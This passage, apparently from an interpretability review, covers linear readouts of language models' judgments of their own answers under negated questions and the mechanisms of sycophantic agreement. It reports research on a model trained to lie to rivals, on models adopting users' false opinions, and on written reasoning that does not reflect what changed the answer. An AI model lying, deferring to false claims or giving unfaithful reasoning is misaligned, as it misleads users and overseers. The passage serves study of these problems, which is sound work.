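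Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (two from the Qwen2.5 family, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered questions in mathematics, science, trivia and general exam subjects, then judged their own answers. The readout is the difference between the average final-layer states for right and wrong answers, taken just before the verdict. Jang and colleagues fitted it only under the ordinary judgment question and applied it unchanged everywhere else. Fourteen combinations of model and dataset had enough wrong answers for the main analysis.

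The readout's average AUROC was 0.815 when the question used "correct?" but only 0.650 when it used "incorrect?". A new readout fitted with labels on the negated question reached 0.805, so the final state still contains the information, but the original direction no longer recovers it reliably.

### Why the ordinary readout fails

The average is 0.650, and the values range from 0.174 to 0.944. The table shows five of the fourteen combinations. The two middle columns give the AUROC of the model's own logit difference, signed so that a higher value means "the answer is correct".

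| Model and dataset | Model's answer, "correct?" | Model's answer, "incorrect?" | Readout, "incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.883 | 0.730 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.838 | 0.432 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.757 | 0.351 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.852 | 0.821 | 0.944 |

Qwen2.5-14B answers the negated trivia questions almost as well as the ordinary ones, but the readout on them is badly inverted. Qwen2.5-7B gets most of the negated exam questions backwards, yet the readout works almost as well as before. This fits the confound described earlier, in which a readout fitted only under "correct?" partly detects the upcoming "Yes". Such a readout inverts when the model applies the negation and keeps working when the model ignores it. Across the fourteen combinations, the drop in the readout's performance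 had a rank correlation of 0.62 with how often the model output the right word. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K doesn't fit the pattern, so the confound is probably not the whole explanation.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes the same confound in a game where a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. The prescribed answer matches the true bit on ally prompts and is its opposite on rival prompts, so on rival prompts a probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1. In a model trained by reinforcement learning to lie to rivals, a probe trained only on ally prompts scored 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts, while a probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations. By the same arithmetic, a readout that scores 0.174 for correctness under "incorrect?" scores 0.826 for the word the model should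 output.

### Removing the expression subspace

Jang and colleagues' correction removes the part of the readout that depends on how the model has to answer:

1. Give the model the same question and proposed answer under two instructions, a and b, and record the final state each time.
2. Subtract one state from the other. The content is the same in both, so the difference h(a) − h(b) reflects the change of instruction.
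3. For each pair of instructions, subtract the average difference over all inputs. Only the part that varies from input to input remains.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. The leading directions become the columns of a matrix E. Jang and colleagues kept only as many as they could reproduce on two separate halves of the inputs, with a median of eight.
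5. Subtract from the readout w the part that lies along those directions, which leaves (I − EEᵀ)w.

"Answer-Polarity Priors" calls the space spanned by E the expression subspace and the corrected readout the isolated judgment. Finding E doesn't require benchmark labels, though finding w still does.

Suppose, in a made-up example with two dimensions, that the first coordinate holds the judgment of the proposed answer and the second is the logit difference between "Yes" and "No".

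| Proposed answer | State under "correct?" | State under "incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| right | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| wrong | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

Under "correct?", half the difference between the right-answer and wrong-answer states gives w = (1, 2). A right answer then scores 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 under "correct?" but 1·1 + 2·(−2) = −3 under "incorrect?", while a wrong answer scores −5 and 3. The readout therefore classifies every answer correctly under "correct?" but gets them all wrong under "incorrect?".

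The paired differences are (0, 4) for the right answer and (0, −4) for the wrong one. Their average is zero, so step 3 changes nothing, and the leading direction is E = (0, 1)ᵀ. The part of w along E is EEᵀw = (0, 2), and removing it leaves (1, 0). Right answers now score 1 and wrong ones −1 under both questions.

The real test is stricter because the negated correctness question is not used to find E. The paired differences come from five ways of answering the ordinary correctness question ("Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", letters assigned either way, and full sentences), plus ordinary and negated questions on two other tasks, entailment (whether a hypothesis follows from a premise) and response safety. To test entailment and safety under negation, Jang and colleagues took the negation pairs from correctness instead.

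### How much the correction recovers

| Task and instruction | Model's answer | Ordinary readout | Isolated judgment | Readout fitted on that instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, "incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
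| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

On all three tasks, the correction performs nearly as well as a readout fitted with labels on the negated question. It also raised the AUROC under negation from 0.545 to 0.798 on Gemma-2-9B, which Jang and colleagues added after finalizing the method and writing down their predictions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary readout fell to 0.42, while the isolated judgment came within 0.007 of the fitted readout.

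A readout fitted on labelled examples in two letter formats, where "A" means correct in one and "B" means correct in the other, scores 0.794 on the negated correctness question, almost as high as the expression subspace. The subspace's main advantage is that it needs no labels from a second format.

Most of the improvement comes from removing directions that represent negation. With paired differences from the entailment and safety negations alone, the method finds about three directions, and removing them gives 0.801 on the negated correctness question. Using the five response formats alone gives only 0.733. Changing the answer symbols has little effect on the uncorrected readout, which scores 0.798 when the answers are "A" and "B" and 0.815 when they are "1" and "0". The readout does worse when the meaning of the answers changes so that "No" or "False" expresses a favourable verdict.

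For the negated question, one direction achieves most of the repair, raising the median AUROC from 0.694 to 0.792, compared with 0.806 for three. (The median of 0.694 and the mean of 0.650 describe the same readout.) When the meanings are reversed, so that "No" means correct, one direction raises the median only from 0.690 to 0.719, and three raise it to 0.770.

Removing other directions doesn't have this effect. Jang and colleagues used the standard methods LEACE and INLP to erase all linear information about which instruction the model had received, and the median on the negated question stayed at 0.695 with LEACE and 0.689 with INLP. This is not very surprising, because a shift that is the same for every input can't change how a readout ranks the inputs. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the readout unchanged, and removing the directions of greatest overall variation lowered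 its AUROC by 0.087.

Another possible explanation is that the paired differences capture cases where the new instruction changed the model's judgment. When the researchers kept only pairs in which the model expressed the same judgment both times, the median was still 0.784. The subspace also worked with five unrelated wordings of the instructions, with a mean of 0.792 under negation.

It is less clear whether the signal is a judgment the model forms when asked. A readout fitted at the last token of the proposed answer, before any question about correctness, already reaches 0.741, and asking the question raises this to 0.812. Much of the signal may therefore be the model's confidence when it wrote the answer, or how plausible the answer looks. The readout transfers to answers written by another model with a loss of at most 0.010, so it isn't just detecting the model's own output. *When Do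 Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured how much plausibility contributed in a small model that judged whether a conclusion followed from premises. The probe scored 0.962 with the premises and still 0.817 without them.

### When the two verdicts conflict

Jang and colleagues also fitted a readout to the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers under the ordinary question, instead of the benchmark labels. The isolated version of this readout, applied under the negated question, still predicted those original verdicts, with a median AUROC of 0.925 over all inputs, compared with 0.354 before the correction. On inputs where the model's verdicts under the two questions conflicted, the median was 0.953. They conclude that the judgment survives even when the model's verdict changes.

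The 0.953 is weaker evidence than it appears. The two verdicts conflict when the model answers both questions with the same word, for example "Yes, it is correct" and "Yes, it is incorrect". On those inputs, the original verdict matches the word the model is about to output under the negated question, so a readout that detected only the next word would score 1.0.

Inputs where the model is consistent are a better test, because negating the question changes the word but not the verdict. Qwen2.5-14B was consistent on 79% of the trivia questions, so a readout of the next word would rank most of them the wrong way round. The uncorrected readout did so, with an AUROC of 0.085, while the isolated readout scored 0.933. Together with the conflicting cases, this is good evidence that the isolated readout follows something other than the word, at least in this model. In Llama-3.1-8B on ARC, a set of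 science questions, the isolated readout scored 0.967 on the conflicts but 0.762 overall, so it may still partly follow the word there.

### Where question polarity disrupts the readout

To find out where the readout starts to fail, Jang and colleagues fitted it separately at five depths, each time under the ordinary question.

| Depth | Readout, "correct?" | Readout, "incorrect?" | Isolated judgment, "incorrect?" |
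|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| 90% | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The question's polarity makes no difference to the readout up to the middle of the network. Negation begins to disrupt the readout somewhere between 50% and 75% of the depth, and the disruption is nearly complete by 90%. Reading the middle layer without the correction gives 0.783 under negation, which is most of what the correction achieves at the end of the network.

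Poulis and colleagues found that probes for negated statements fail in early layers and recover in the middle. Their result seems to conflict with this one because the two studies probe for different things. A probe on "Paris is not in France" has to combine the match between city and country with the "not", whereas a readout of whether a proposed answer is right has to leave out the question's negation. Both results fit the order proposed earlier, with t_P before t_G, which also agrees with the idea of a Latent Evaluator in the middle layers followed by components specific to the answer format.

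A simpler possible cause of the late failure is that the model registers the instruction only in late layers. Jang and colleagues argue against this because, when the instruction comes before the question, a classifier can identify the instruction almost perfectly before any answer token appears. But that measurement compares positions in the prompt and doesn't show at which layer the last position receives the information.

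### Does the model use the isolated judgment?

Jang and colleagues claim a separation in the hidden states, not in the mechanism that produces the answer. The steering experiment described earlier doesn't extend the claim to that mechanism. In that experiment, adding one standard deviation of the readout direction at 75% of the depth had an effect of 2.39 logits for "Yes" and "No", 1.30 when "A" meant correct, and 0.46 when "B" meant correct.

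In the two letter formats, half the sum of the direction's effects, 0.88, is its push towards whichever letter means "correct", and half the difference, 0.42, is its push towards the letter A itself. At 50% of the depth, the effects were 0.61 and 0.49, so the push towards "correct" was 0.55 and the push towards A only 0.06. The direction therefore affects the verdict more selectively in the middle of the network, which fits the readout results. The behavioural effects were modest. Going from one standard deviation below to one above increased the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3, 4.3 and 2.7 percentage points in the three formats.

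But the researchers steered with the uncorrected readout, and never under the negated question. Adding the isolated part and the removed part separately, under both questions, would show whether the isolated part affects the verdict and the removed part affects the answer word.

The isolated part may have little effect. Jayabahu's ally-trained direction read the truth poorly on rival prompts, yet in one steering test it varied the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93% when the secret bit was 1. The direction that read the truth well varied the share only between 37% and 52%.

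Some causal evidence comes from comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes recovered the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until they were fine-tuned. Laubrock then exchanged internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of four models. From about the middle of the network onwards, the improvement came from the states at the positions after the statement, not from those of the statement itself. This suggests that the base models represented the truth but didn't use it in their answers. The test used negated statements, though, not questions that ask for the opposite property.

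### The lean that AUROC cannot detect

As with truth probes, none of these AUROC results can reveal a constant lean towards "Yes" or "No". In the two-dimensional example, adding 3 to the second coordinate of all four states changes the logit differences to 5 and 1 under "correct?" and to 1 and 5 under "incorrect?", so the model answers "Yes" to everything. The paired differences, w, E and all rankings stay the same, so the isolated judgment and the model's own logit difference under each question still have AUROCs of 1.0.

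The method would also miss a lean that appears only under the negated question. That lean would add the same amount to every paired difference, and step 3 subtracts it as part of the average. The method builds the expression subspace from whatever interferes with ranking, so a default answer need not fall inside it.

Villuri and colleagues found Qwen3-0.6B in this state. It answered "YES" to all 1,200 of their questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half the conclusions were invalid. Its logit difference still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, but the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest values favoured "YES". Subtracting one constant, estimated on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the average to 0.01 standard deviations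 above zero while largely preserving the ranking.

The model's lean toward "YES" didn't depend on the order of the options. The model still rarely said "NO" when the question was negated, which suggests that it prefers the word "YES" or affirming the question, rather than calling conclusions valid. Correcting for the lean with an estimate from inputs without content raised accuracy only to 55.9%, so researchers need to measure the lean on real questions. The lean doesn't come only from training the model to please people, since the base version had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations.

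Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a judge's evidence separates the two classes, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the judge needs before giving one answer. AUROC measures only sensitivity. Laubrock points out that a bias towards one answer shifts all scores equally, so it can't push a ranking below chance. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC of 0.351 on negated exam questions must therefore have another cause, most likely a failure to apply the negation.

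A fixed threshold can fail even when the ranking is stable. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a threshold tuned on textbook-style medical questions did not transfer to other styles, even where the AUROC was stable. Anyone using the isolated judgment to accept or reject answers would need to check its threshold under each instruction.

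Averaging the logit difference over a balanced set of questions in both polarities, as in the four-term example, reveals a lean. For the example with 3 added, the average is (5 + 1 + 1 + 5)/4 = 3, which equals the lean. *RBCorr* (2026) uses similar averages to correct response bias.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored the evidence for acting from −3 to +3 by a fixed rule. They then estimated each model's threshold, the score at which it is equally likely to approve or reject using the tool, for these ordinary questions and for reversed ones such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means approval. Reluctance to approve tools raises the threshold for both kinds of question, while a preference for "No" raises it for ordinary questions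 and lowers it for reversed ones. Half the sum of the two thresholds therefore gives the reluctance, and half their difference (ordinary minus reversed) gives the preference for "No".

| Model | Threshold, ordinary question | Reluctance to approve | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.57 | −0.42 | 3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.07 | −0.17 | 3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −0.86 | 3.42 |
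| Gemma-2-27B | 2.50 | 2.80 | −0.30 |
| Phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.19 | −0.74 |

These models all seem reluctant under the ordinary question. For the three Qwen3.5 models tested and GLM-4-32B, this is almost entirely a preference for "No", and they usually answer "No" to the reversed questions as well. For Gemma-2-27B and Phi-4, the reluctance reflects a negative judgment of the tools, since they switch to "Yes" when asked whether using one is a mistake. Thresholds beyond 3 lie outside the evidence scale, so their exact sizes are unreliable. The measured preference for "No" also includes any effect of the word's position and any reluctance to affirm the question.

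Jang and colleagues recorded the logit differences needed for such a calculation, but they scored them by AUROC and didn't report their averages. Some of their results suggest a lean towards one word. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same word to "correct?" and "incorrect?" on 78% of the ARC questions, and its logit difference had an AUROC of 0.528 under "incorrect?". If the model had read "incorrect" as "correct", the AUROC would have been about 0.30, the mirror image of its 0.698 under the ordinary question. A value close to chance suggests that the model responded to the negated question in much the same way whatever the proposed answer was. The balanced average would show whether the model leans towards one word, and splitting that average by layer would show whether the lean arises at the same depth as the disruption of the readout.

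## How a user's stated opinion produces agreement

Unlike a lean towards "Yes", sycophancy requires a stated opinion from the user, and the answer that agrees with it depends on how the question is asked. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model agrees by answering "Yes" to "Is Sydney correct?", "No" to "Is Sydney incorrect?" and "B" if Sydney is option B.

The four-term formula for the logit difference needs one more term to describe this. Let o be +1 if the user calls the proposed answer right, −1 if the user calls it wrong, and 0 if the user says nothing about it. Then

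Δ = b + u·q + w·t + c·t·q + s·o·q,

where s is the strength of agreement. In the earlier worked example, a wrong answer gave Δ = −2.9 under "correct?" and 0.5 under "incorrect?". If s is 4 and the user calls that answer right, the values become 1.1 and −3.5. The same opinion changes "No" to "Yes" for one question and "Yes" to "No" for the other. With no opinion, the new term is zero and b is still there, so researchers could explain s completely without learning anything about b.

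### Three versions of one question

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, followed a user's opinion through three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran four-choice questions, mostly from the sciences and medicine, in three versions:

- The plain run contains no opinion. In their example the model correctly answers (D), helium.
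- The deceptive run adds "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen, and the model answers (B).
- The label-swapped run contains no opinion but exchanges the letters of the two options, leaving their text in place. Helium is now option B, and the model answers (B) because that is correct.

The answer changes from D to B in both altered runs, but for different reasons. A component that outputs the model's selected answer should matter in both runs, while one that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the deceptive run.

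Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly even after they swapped labels or texts. For 32.8% of these questions, at least one false opinion changed Llama's answer. For each question whose answer changed, they used the false opinion with the strongest effect, so the results describe clear cases of sycophancy rather than typical conversations.

They began with the logit lens, comparing only the scores of the four letters. In Llama, which has 32 layers numbered from zero, each letter's probability stays near 25% through layer 16. After that, the correct letter's probability rises sharply in the plain run, and the user's letter's probability rises sharply in the deceptive run. The lens alone shows no effect of the opinion before layer 17.

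Activation patching gave a different result. At each layer, the researchers copied the last position's residual stream from the plain run into one of the altered runs and measured how much of the original preference returned:

recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ in the altered run) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ in the altered run).

Here Δ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. If Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%.

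In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, which agrees with the lens. In the deceptive run, it began to rise at about layer 12, so the opinion must have reached the last position several layers before any letter gained an advantage. The user's sentence is still in the prompt after the patch, so later layers could read it again, but the recovery shows that they don't fully do so.

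### Why the logit lens misses the opinion

The lens measures only the part of a vector that already favours one output token over another. Suppose the last position's state has two coordinates. The first is the logit of B minus the logit of D. The second is 1 if the user prefers B and 0 otherwise, and has no direct effect on either logit.

An early head writes the user's preference into the second coordinate, changing the state from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The lens still shows a difference of 0. A later head then adds −3 + 5y to the first coordinate, where y is the second coordinate. The first coordinate becomes −3 without the opinion and 2 with it, which changes the model's answer from D to B. Resetting y to 0 before the later head runs restores the answer D, so patching detects the opinion before it affects the lens reading.

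Chen and colleagues propose that the opinion works roughly as a reference to the option the user prefers, which later layers have to look up in the prompt. To test this, they copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions. A reference should lose its meaning in another prompt, whereas a representation of the answer itself should make that answer more likely there too. Copying outputs from early heads had about one-fifth of the effect of copying outputs from late heads. This supports their proposal, although late heads might have a larger effect in any prompt because they are closer to the model's output.

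### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

The researchers next patched individual attention heads. Among heads up to layer 16, a head's effect in the deceptive run was only weakly correlated with its effect in the label-swapped run (r = 0.26). From layer 17 on, the correlation was 0.85. The researchers call the influential early heads "opinion heads" and the influential late ones "answer retrieval heads".

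Linear probes support this division. In the deceptive run, probes on the opinion heads' outputs could decode the user's wrong answer but largely not the correct one. In the plain run, neither answer was easy to decode. Probes on the retrieval heads' outputs could decode whichever answer the model was about to give, so the same late heads deliver the answer whether it is correct or sycophantic.

In Llama, a few opinion heads account for most of the effect. Copying the top four heads' outputs from the plain run reduced agreement with the false opinion from 100% to 13.5%. The effect is more spread out in Mistral and Gemma, where copying the outputs of ten heads left agreement at 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

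Ablating one of these heads (setting its output to zero) raised Llama's accuracy in the deceptive run from 0% to as much as 44%. It lowered accuracy in the plain run, which tests whether the model needs the head for anything else, by at most 6 percentage points. In Mistral and Gemma, ablating the best single head raised accuracy in the deceptive run by only 16 and 18 points.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) describes heads with the opposite effect. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%. Pandey found them by comparing prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right. Because both kinds of prompt contain an opinion, the comparison probably selects heads that respond to whether the opinion is true, as Chen and colleagues point out. The rise in agreement fits that explanation, because a model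 that loses its signal that a user is wrong should be less likely to disagree.

### Copying, describing and doubting

None of Llama's ten leading opinion heads met the standard criteria for an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. In the main experiment, the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the researchers start the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (". An induction head would produce "B" here without representing anyone's opinion. Most of the same opinion heads also mattered when there was no letter to copy.

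| How the user's view appears | Correlation of early heads' effects | Top 10 heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to a free-form trivia question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Names another letter after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Expresses doubt without naming an answer | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows compare each format with the original. In the description format, the user might call hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The last row compares "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" with an otherwise similar challenge that names an alternative.

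When the user expresses doubt without naming an alternative, the challenge seems to work by weakening the model's original answer. Some heads that opposed the change when the user named an alternative promoted it in this case. After the challenge, several of these heads encoded the model's original correct answer. Restoring their earlier outputs also brought that answer back, so they probably suppress it. This result is less general than the others because doubt changed so few of Gemma's answers that only 12 examples were usable.

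The two kinds of challenge therefore have little in common, although researchers call both outcomes sycophancy. In one, the model adopts the user's answer, and in the other it drops its own answer and has to choose a replacement the user never mentioned.

### At what depth does agreement appear?

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded that agreement emerges in late layers. They gave seven models questions along with a user's randomly chosen wrong opinion, and the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions the models couldn't answer even without the opinion, where a guess would sometimes match the user's answer.

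To track the preference through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they applied the logit lens and rescaled the four letters' scores:

Decision Score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min).

The lowest-scoring letter always gets 0 and the highest gets 1, so logits of 1, 2, 3 and 5 give the same scores as 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The measure therefore shows the order of the options but not how strongly the model prefers one. The curves for runs with and without an opinion separated around layers 16 to 19, with a turning point near layer 19.

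Wang and colleagues also compared the full output distributions that the lens gives at each layer. These differed little until the last layers, so they proposed two stages, a shift in the preferred answer followed by a deeper change in the model's representations. But both measures depend on the lens, so neither could detect an opinion that is not yet in output form. In their patching experiment, they copied Llama's state at layer 32 from a run with an opinion into a plain run, which raised agreement to 47%. This doesn't show where the agreement began either, because the state at layer 32 contains the result of everything that happened earlier.

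Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied answers that change from correct to incorrect after a user asks "are you sure?" They trained linear probes to distinguish dialogues in which Gemma-3-4B changed its answer this way from dialogues in which it didn't. Probe accuracy was high even in early layers and peaked at 99.6% in the residual stream at layer 15. When probes were trained on individual attention heads, only those for a small group of heads in the middle layers were accurate.

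That accuracy may overstate how well the probes detect a decision to give in. In the example dialogues, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the other reply defends the original answer, so a probe could succeed by recognising the wording. Steering provides better evidence that the heads matter. Pushing their outputs along the probe directions reduced reversals from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, though only from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma.

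Genadi and colleagues also found that the most predictive heads attend mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's apology. About a third of these heads ranked among the top heads for a known truthfulness direction, but the two sets of probe directions were slightly opposed, with an average cosine of −0.22. Resisting a challenge and answering correctly initially therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

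Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens instead of the logit lens in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original answer and the biased one scored about equally through the early and middle layers, and a preference between them appeared in later layers.

| Study | Model | Measure | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Patching the last position | From about layer 12 of 32 |
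| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Logit lens, four letters | From layer 17 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Decision Score | Layers 16 to 19 |
| Genadi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Linear probes | Strongest at layers 10 to 15 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Tuned lens | Middle to late layers |

The studies agree that a preference for the user's answer becomes visible in output form only from about the middle of the network. In Llama, two different lens measures place this at almost the same layers. The studies disagree about where the process starts, and patching is a better guide to that than the lens. Similarly, in models that compare two answers, patching changes the verdict well before the layers where the lens reveals it.

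The studies also disagree about whether it matters who holds the opinion. Wang and colleagues found that a model's agreement rate changed by at most 4.4 percentage points when the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. Feng and colleagues compared a user's suggestion with one from "a Stanford professor". When the models answered without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer for the user's suggestion 38% of the time and for the professor's 84% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B did so about 51% of the time for each.

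### How the preference shifts during written reasoning

Feng and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before answering usually made models less sycophantic. Qwen2.5-7B switched from a correct answer to the user's suggestion in 38% of cases without reasoning and 8% with it. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning raised the rate from 8% to 17%.

To see how this happens in three open models, the researchers divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal segments. They used the tuned lens at each point to measure the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the sycophantic one. They sorted the examples into four groups, according to whether the model gave in with and without reasoning.

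When reasoning corrected the answer, the difference shifted from favoring the sycophantic answer to favoring the original one. When reasoning caused the model to give in, the difference shifted the other way. The preference for the user's answer grew stronger when the model gave in under both conditions, and the difference remained stable when the model never gave in. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed when the model reads the prompt.

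Sorting by the final answer makes much of this pattern unavoidable, because the preference must end up favoring the answer the model gives. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt led to one piece of reasoning and one answer. The results still show that the initial preference measured with the lens doesn't reliably predict that answer.

Asking for reasoning also moved the preference away from the user's answer before the model had written anything. This might be an early benefit of the instruction. It might also only look like reduced sycophancy, because a model about to write an explanation is unlikely to favour either answer word yet, so its preference would shrink towards zero.

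The written reasoning rarely explains the correction. In most corrected examples, it neither mentioned the suggestion nor examined the suggested answer more closely than usual. When the model adopted the suggested answer on questions with a correct answer, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched to the suggested one at the end. The written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether an opinion influenced the answer.

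### Where the tendency comes from in training

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Seven of its ten strongest early heads and nine of its ten strongest late heads were also among the top ten in the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. The effect of the late heads was nearly the same in both, at 0.118 and 0.117.

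Pre-training therefore seems to create both groups, while later training strengthens the opinion heads. This conclusion is limited because the researchers used a different prompt for the base model. A base model has no convention that "I" means a user, so they stated the wrong answer as a fact: "The answer is (B)." The early heads in the base model may respond to any answer stated in the text, and come to carry what a person believes only during later training.

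Later training can increase agreement when human or AI raters reward replies that match the user's view. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious way. They studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They asked each version 1,000 questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways without suggesting another answer.

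The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. The rate rose to 32% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. It stayed near that level through the final stage of training.

The preference data did not obviously reward deferring to the user. Blank and colleagues used another model to rate agreement with the user's views, and found it in 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two replies endorsed a false premise, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time.

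They suspected the two "teacher" models that had written the replies. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to challenges far more often. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen replies from the rejected ones, so it might train a model to give in more often even when the training prompts have nothing to do with disagreement.

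To test this, the researchers trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows three of the pairs, each in both directions. The student's rate before this training was 12.5%.

| Teacher of chosen replies (its rate) | Teacher of rejected replies (its rate) | Student's rate |
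|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The OLMo-2 pair is good evidence for the explanation, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and the student still followed it. The last pair counts against the explanation, because choosing Qwen3-14B's replies nearly doubled the student's rate even though Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B. Some other difference between larger and smaller teachers must also matter, at least in the Qwen3 family.

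The contrast between good and bad replies is an important part of the effect. Training on the chosen replies alone raised the sycophancy rate to only 21.3%, while six other methods that use this contrast raised it at least as much as DPO. Removing 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference, so the signal appears to be spread thinly across the data. But preference training lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0% in Tülu-3-8B, where an AI judge picked the replies from many different models.

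The increase in OLMo-3 occurred when the user expressed doubt, not when the user stated an opinion. When the challenge named a wrong answer, the model already adopted it 97.5% of the time before DPO, so there was almost no room for an increase, and the rate afterwards was 96.7%. In Llama, the two kinds of challenge rely on largely different heads, so DPO may have strengthened the heads that respond to doubt without changing those that respond to stated opinions. Nobody has yet compared the heads in OLMo-3 before and after DPO.

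### Do any of these components favour "Yes" without an opinion?

None of these experiments measured whether the components they identified make a model favour "Yes" when nobody has stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues' plain runs contain no opinion, but the model answers with letters, not "Yes" or "No". Removing the opinion heads barely affected accuracy in those runs, which suggests that the heads do little without an opinion in the prompt. The heads could still add a constant bias towards "Yes", which probes and matched patching would miss. Zeroing them on balanced yes/no questions would test this directly.

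Pandey came closest to such a test. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads for false user opinions were also top heads for distinguishing true from false statements when no user was involved. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B barely changed accuracy on isolated statements, which was 69% before and 70% after.

Accuracy can stay almost the same when the lean changes, though. Suppose a model calls 85 of 100 true statements and 47 of 100 false ones true. Its accuracy is 69%, and 66% of its answers are "True". If silencing some heads changes those counts to 71 and 31, accuracy is 70%, but only 51% of the answers are "True". So we can't tell from Pandey's accuracy figures whether the heads contributed to such a lean. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% before and after silencing, which is also what a model would score on a balanced set by always giving the same answer.

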